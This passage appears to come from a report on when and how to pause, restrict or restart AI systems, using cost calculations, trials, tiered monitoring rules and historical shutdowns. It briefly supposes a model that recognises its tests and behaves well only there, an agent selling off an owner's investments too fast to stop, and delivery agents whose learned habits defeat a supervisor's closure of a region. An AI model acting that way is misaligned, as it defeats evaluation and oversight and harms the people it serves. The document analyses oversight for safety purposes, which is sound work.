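An action can be easy to reverse while its consequences are permanent, as with the refusals that honest customers receive under a strict threshold.

Stopping an activity can also have effects that outlast the stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. The government could lift the order at any time, but Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. According to one legal study that Perez cites, deepwater permits fell by about 71%. The disaster itself and the stricter rules that followed probably contributed to these outcomes, so the figures overstate the effect of the halt alone.

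Stopping an AI agent and repairing its effects are separate jobs that may fall to different organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would have a governance body decide in advance which of an agent's actions are reversible. Each tool with reversible effects would have a named compensating action, which an automatic circuit breaker could trigger without waiting for a person to file a request.

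The comparison should also include leaving the system alone. This costs nothing today, and the operator can intervene at any time, but if the system is giving patients wrong advice, the harm may be harder to reverse than the effects of any intervention.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. They showed that when more information is coming, people should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than if they compared only average outcomes. Waiting keeps both choices open until the information arrives, a benefit economists call option value.

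Publishing a model's weights is a step of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 10 in each of two periods but has a 15% chance of a defect that causes 50 in harm in each period it runs. Its expected value is 10 − 0.15 × 50, or 2.5 a period. A developer that publishes now cannot take the weights back, so its expected total is 5. If it instead spends the first period on offline tests that reveal whether the model has the defect, it can publish only if there is no defect, which gives an expected value of 0.85 × 10, or 8.5. The developer should therefore wait, even though publishing now has a positive expected value. Waiting without testing would be worth only 2.5, so the option value is 8.5 − 2.5, or 6.

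The insurer's choice is different because it can switch its chatbot off. Suppose the gains and harms are the same but the chance of a defect is 30%, so running the chatbot has an expected value of 10 − 15, or −5 a period. If the insurer knows by the second period whether the chatbot is defective, it will run it only if it is sound, and the second period has an expected value of 0.7 × 10, or 7.

| What the insurer does in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
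|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the chatbot for everyone | −5 | 7 | 2 |
| Runs it for 10% of customers | −0.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Pauses it and tests offline | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Pauses it and learns nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the insurer learns nothing during a pause, restarting the chatbot would still have an expected value of −5, so the chatbot stays off. Pausing is the best choice in the table if the insurer can run good tests in the meantime, but otherwise it is worse than running the chatbot for everyone. So the insurer can't rank pausing and running until it knows whether it can gather evidence while the chatbot is off. Replaying old conversations could show that the chatbot misstates flood cover, but not how many real customers give up on a valid claim after a confusing answer.

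The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was a useful kind of pause. Perez notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. The aircraft returned in November 2020, about twenty months later, with changed software and new pilot training. The regulator had set no date for its return. Each aircraft could fly again once it had the required corrections, and the work could be done without carrying passengers.

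*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for companies deciding whether to adopt AI: they can deploy it, run a pilot or wait. A company that waits can see how much the technology improves before deciding whether to pay for full deployment, but it learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation. A pilot provides that knowledge at a limited cost, and the company can still decide on full deployment later.

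The default that Han and Boyle propose has a weakness. If restoring a system always requires new evidence and only live use can produce it, the system stays off permanently. They accept permanent shutdown as a legitimate outcome when nobody can restart a system safely. But a system might also stay off because nobody has a permitted way to find out whether restarting it is safe. The rule for restarting should therefore allow a small, supervised trial when offline tests cannot settle the question.

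The example also assumes that the chatbot's benefit is modest. If running it were worth more than 15 a period, the benefit would exceed the expected harm, and running it for everyone would be the best choice. The benefit could easily be that large for a service that people depend on.

#### When to pause

A developer that has decided on one pause still has to choose when to take it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing now with pausing later, when the models are stronger. An early pause protects more of the development that follows. A later one may teach more, since stronger models can help with safety research and the findings have less time to become outdated. If research is equally productive at both times and its results stay valid, the early pause is better. Waiting is better only when stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings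 would have become outdated. Both may well be true of current AI, but a developer that wants to postpone a pause can always make this argument, so it should have to show how much more it expects to learn by waiting.

### How much a small trial reveals

The 10% trial did well in the example because it was certain to reveal any defect. Real trials can miss defects, and the more serious failures are often the rarer ones.

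Suppose a sound chatbot never produces a certain kind of failure, and a defective one produces it at random. The total harm from the defect stays at 50 a period, so the fewer failures there are, the more harm each one does. If the trial shows no failure, the chatbot may still be defective, and running it in the second period would then give a net loss of 40. Let m be the chance that the trial misses a defect. The second period is then worth 7 − 0.3 × 40 × m, or 7 − 12m. If that is negative, the insurer does better to leave the chatbot off.

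| Average failures per period if everyone used a defective chatbot | Chance that a 10% trial shows at least one | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 6.4 |
| 20 | 86% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 39% | −0.5 |

With ten failures a period, the trial is worth about as much as running the chatbot for everyone. With five failures, even a clean trial leaves the chance of a defect at about 21%, slightly too high to justify running the chatbot, so the insurer has risked harming its customers for no benefit. A larger trial can be better in such cases. With ten failures a period, including 30% of customers raises the trial's value from 2.1 to 4.9.

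Offline tests can also miss defects. The pause beat a perfect trial by only 0.5, and that lead disappears if the tests miss more than about 4% of defects. If they miss more than about 42%, the pause is worse than running the chatbot for everyone. A model that recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those would exceed the 42% threshold.

### A tiered rule for choosing a restriction

An operator with many systems can't do a calculation like this for every alarm, so it may prefer a rule that ties the response to the estimated risk. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) illustrates such a rule with an AI assistant that gives doctors information about medicines. The assistant searches several sources, including one of doubtful origin. When a doctor asks about taking two medicines together, it answers that no special review or monitoring is needed.

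The monitoring system has no medical expertise. It assigns a 96% probability to a cautious reply to such a question, for instance one that cites a source or recommends a review. It gave this blunt reply only 4%, which is low enough to flag it for investigation. The system then estimates whether the trouble lies in the data, the hardware or the model. It represents the hidden risk from the data as a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The risk rating is the probability that the hidden value is above zero, which is 0.977 for the data, compared with 0.011 for the hardware and 0.036 for the model.

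The rule for the data has three tiers:

| Risk rating | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.30 | Leave the sources as they are |
| Above 0.30 and up to 0.90 | Turn off the doubtful source and use an approved one |
| Above 0.90 | Also require two independent approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer |

A rating of 0.977 leads to the strictest response. Banerjee and Raju argue that this response is justified even before anyone knows whether the answer was wrong, because the restriction is reversible, applies to the most likely cause and limits the damage from a confident mistake. Their model predicts that the rating will then fall to about 0.02.

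Banerjee and Raju chose the probabilities, the bell curves and the predicted effect of the restriction as an illustration, and they have not tested the framework in experiments. The predicted fall to 0.02 is therefore not evidence that the restriction would work.

The tiers also leave out how bad the harm would be. A rating of 0.95 leads to the same response whether the likely mistake is a misspelt name or a fatal dose. The wider framework includes the cost of regulation, and an operator could use costs to set the tiers. Suppose a fault in the data would cost 100. Turning off the doubtful source costs 5 and prevents 80% of the harm. Adding a two-source requirement brings the total cost to 15 and prevents 95%. If the rating is the probability of a fault, turning off the source is worthwhile above about 6%, and adding the two-source requirement is worthwhile above about 67%. At these costs,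 the hospital would respond much too late under the original tiers.

### When the cheapest reversible action is wrong

If no cause stands out, Banerjee and Raju suggest a cheap, reversible action such as more logging. Many operators would extend this into a general rule to try the cheapest reversible action first and move to a stronger one only if it fails. This rule fails in several situations, but there is a good case for it. A cheap action does little harm if the alarm was false, and it may solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues recommend graded restrictions partly because developers will act sooner, as a precaution, if they don't have to choose between doing nothing and a full shutdown.

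#### Harm that is fast or permanent

In one scenario in Perez, an AI agent sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Reversing the trades is slow, expensive and incomplete. Suppose the agent makes 200 trades a minute and the owner first tries lowering the limit on the size of each trade. If it takes ten minutes to see whether this works, the agent will have made another 2,000 trades. The owner should stop the agent first and look for a less drastic solution afterwards.

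When harm would occur before the system could be stopped, the operator has to limit the system beforehand. Perez compares this to a railway, where no rule can shorten a train's braking distance, but a speed limit can keep that distance safe. A cap of ten trades a minute would have the same effect on the agent.

#### A series of small fixes

A series of small fixes can delay a necessary stop, even if each fix looks sensible by itself. Suppose a fault in the insurer's chatbot causes 10 units of harm a week, and stopping the chatbot for a proper repair costs 25 units. A quick fix costs 1 unit and takes a week to evaluate, and if it fails, the harm continues for that week.

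If the first fix has a 50% chance of working, it saves an expected 12.5 on the repair and costs an expected 6, so the insurer should try it. If it fails, the easiest explanation was wrong, and the next fix may have only a 25% chance of working. It would save an expected 6.25 but cost an expected 8.5, so the insurer should stop the chatbot instead. A team that tries four fixes, all of which fail, will have lost 44 before it pays the 25 for the repair.

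Aviation shows how strong the temptation to carry on can be. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a 2017 safety study that Perez cites. Most who continue land safely, which probably makes the next pilot more willing to continue. The insurer can guard against this temptation by deciding before the first fix how many fixes it will try, or how much harm it will accept before stopping the chatbot.

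#### Services that people cannot lose

A pause is easy to reverse, but even an hour's pause may have irreversible consequences for an emergency service. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but also to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The exemptions and fallbacks that O'Brien and colleagues propose for safety-critical customers matter most in such cases, because an operator without either has only bad options when a warning comes.

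#### Restrictions that no longer work

A restriction that is easy to impose may also have stopped working without anyone noticing. Han and Boyle imagine a group of AI agents that organises deliveries. At first every delivery needs a newly planned route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Later, some agents learn to store old routes and others learn to repair broken connections. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but deliveries into the closed region continue, even though every agent is doing its assigned job.

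A gate that checks for current permission before any vehicle leaves would solve this if the supervisor installs and tests it before the old method fails. Han and Boyle suggest recording what each restriction assumes and which events should prompt a new check. Without such tests, the cheapest action in an emergency plan may have no effect.

It would be better to take the least disruptive action that keeps the harm acceptable until the next review than to try the least disruptive action first regardless, and to write down at once what will happen if it fails. That action may still be a small settings change for a chatbot that answers slowly, but for an agent that is emptying a bank account, it is stopping the agent completely.

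### Precaution and the cost of false alarms

The case for precaution is strongest when a missed fault could kill people and a needless stop only costs money. Airlines lost a lot of money while their aircraft were grounded, but they could in principle be compensated, unlike passengers killed in a third crash. Precaution also makes sense when evidence will arrive soon, because a short pause does little harm and keeps the choice open.

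The costs of false alarms also add up. Suppose a monitor triggers 20 pauses a year, and only one responds to a real fault. If each pause costs 2 and the fault would have cost 30, the insurer spends 40 to prevent a loss of 30. It would do better to have someone spend an hour checking each alarm before pausing the chatbot.

People also learn to explain away frequent alarms. In 2014, a toxic gas leak killed four workers at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas. Perez cites the official investigation, which found that alarms had sounded in the control room but staff blamed the high pressure on a common, long-standing problem.

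Fear of false alarms can be just as dangerous. Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to its escalators' stop buttons because it worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority ran a public campaign after the fatal escalator accident of February 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes.

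When a US court suspended the Gulf drilling moratorium, it objected that the government had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The same objection applies to withdrawing all of a developer's models because one has a flaw. In the first hours, when nobody knows which other models share the flaw, withdrawing them all may be the only responsible choice. After that, the authority should restore the models it can show are unaffected.

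#### Harm as a cost or as a fixed limit

In the calculations so far, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. An operator can instead set a fixed limit that no benefit justifies exceeding. This can change the decision. The insurer's 10% trial had a calculated value of 6.5, but it carried a 30% chance of exposing customers to a defect. A 5% limit on that chance would rule out the trial.

Han and Boyle combine a ceiling on risk with a floor on service. Suppose a hospital allows at most one wrong all-clear per 1,000 scans and must read at least 30 of its 40 daily scans on the same day. Its options might be:

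| Option | Wrong all-clears per 1,000 scans | Scans read the same day |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tool reads every scan alone | 3 | 40 |
| The tool reads every scan and a doctor rereads the doubtful ones | 0.8 | 32 |
| Doctors read every scan | 0.5 | 20 |
| Nobody reads any scans | 0 | 0 |

Only the combination of tool and doctor meets both limits. A total shutdown meets any limit on risk, but it fails any minimum service requirement above zero. If no doctors are free to reread scans, the hospital has no acceptable option, and it needs to find this out before the tool goes wrong.

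Fixed limits suit harms that money cannot compensate for, or that fall on people who gain nothing from the system. They are also useful when nobody can estimate the harm to within a factor of a thousand, because a cost calculation can then justify almost anything. Some uses are illegal whatever their benefits. Banerjee and Raju propose setting a maximum allowable risk for each part of a system, but only after the organisation has checked that the use is permitted.

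But someone still has to weigh costs to choose the limit. Suppose an operator spends €1 million to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The operator is implicitly paying €10 billion for each disaster prevented. That would be a low price for preventing a major pandemic but far too much for preventing an hour-long chatbot outage. Working out this implied price is a good way to check a limit before adopting it.

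The limit also determines whose safety and whose access to the service count. Han and Boyle therefore want both numbers to have an explicit owner and the harm to be defined before testing, so that nobody can make a system look safe by narrowing the definition. At the hospital, the department that saves money by using the tool should not decide how many wrong all-clears are acceptable.
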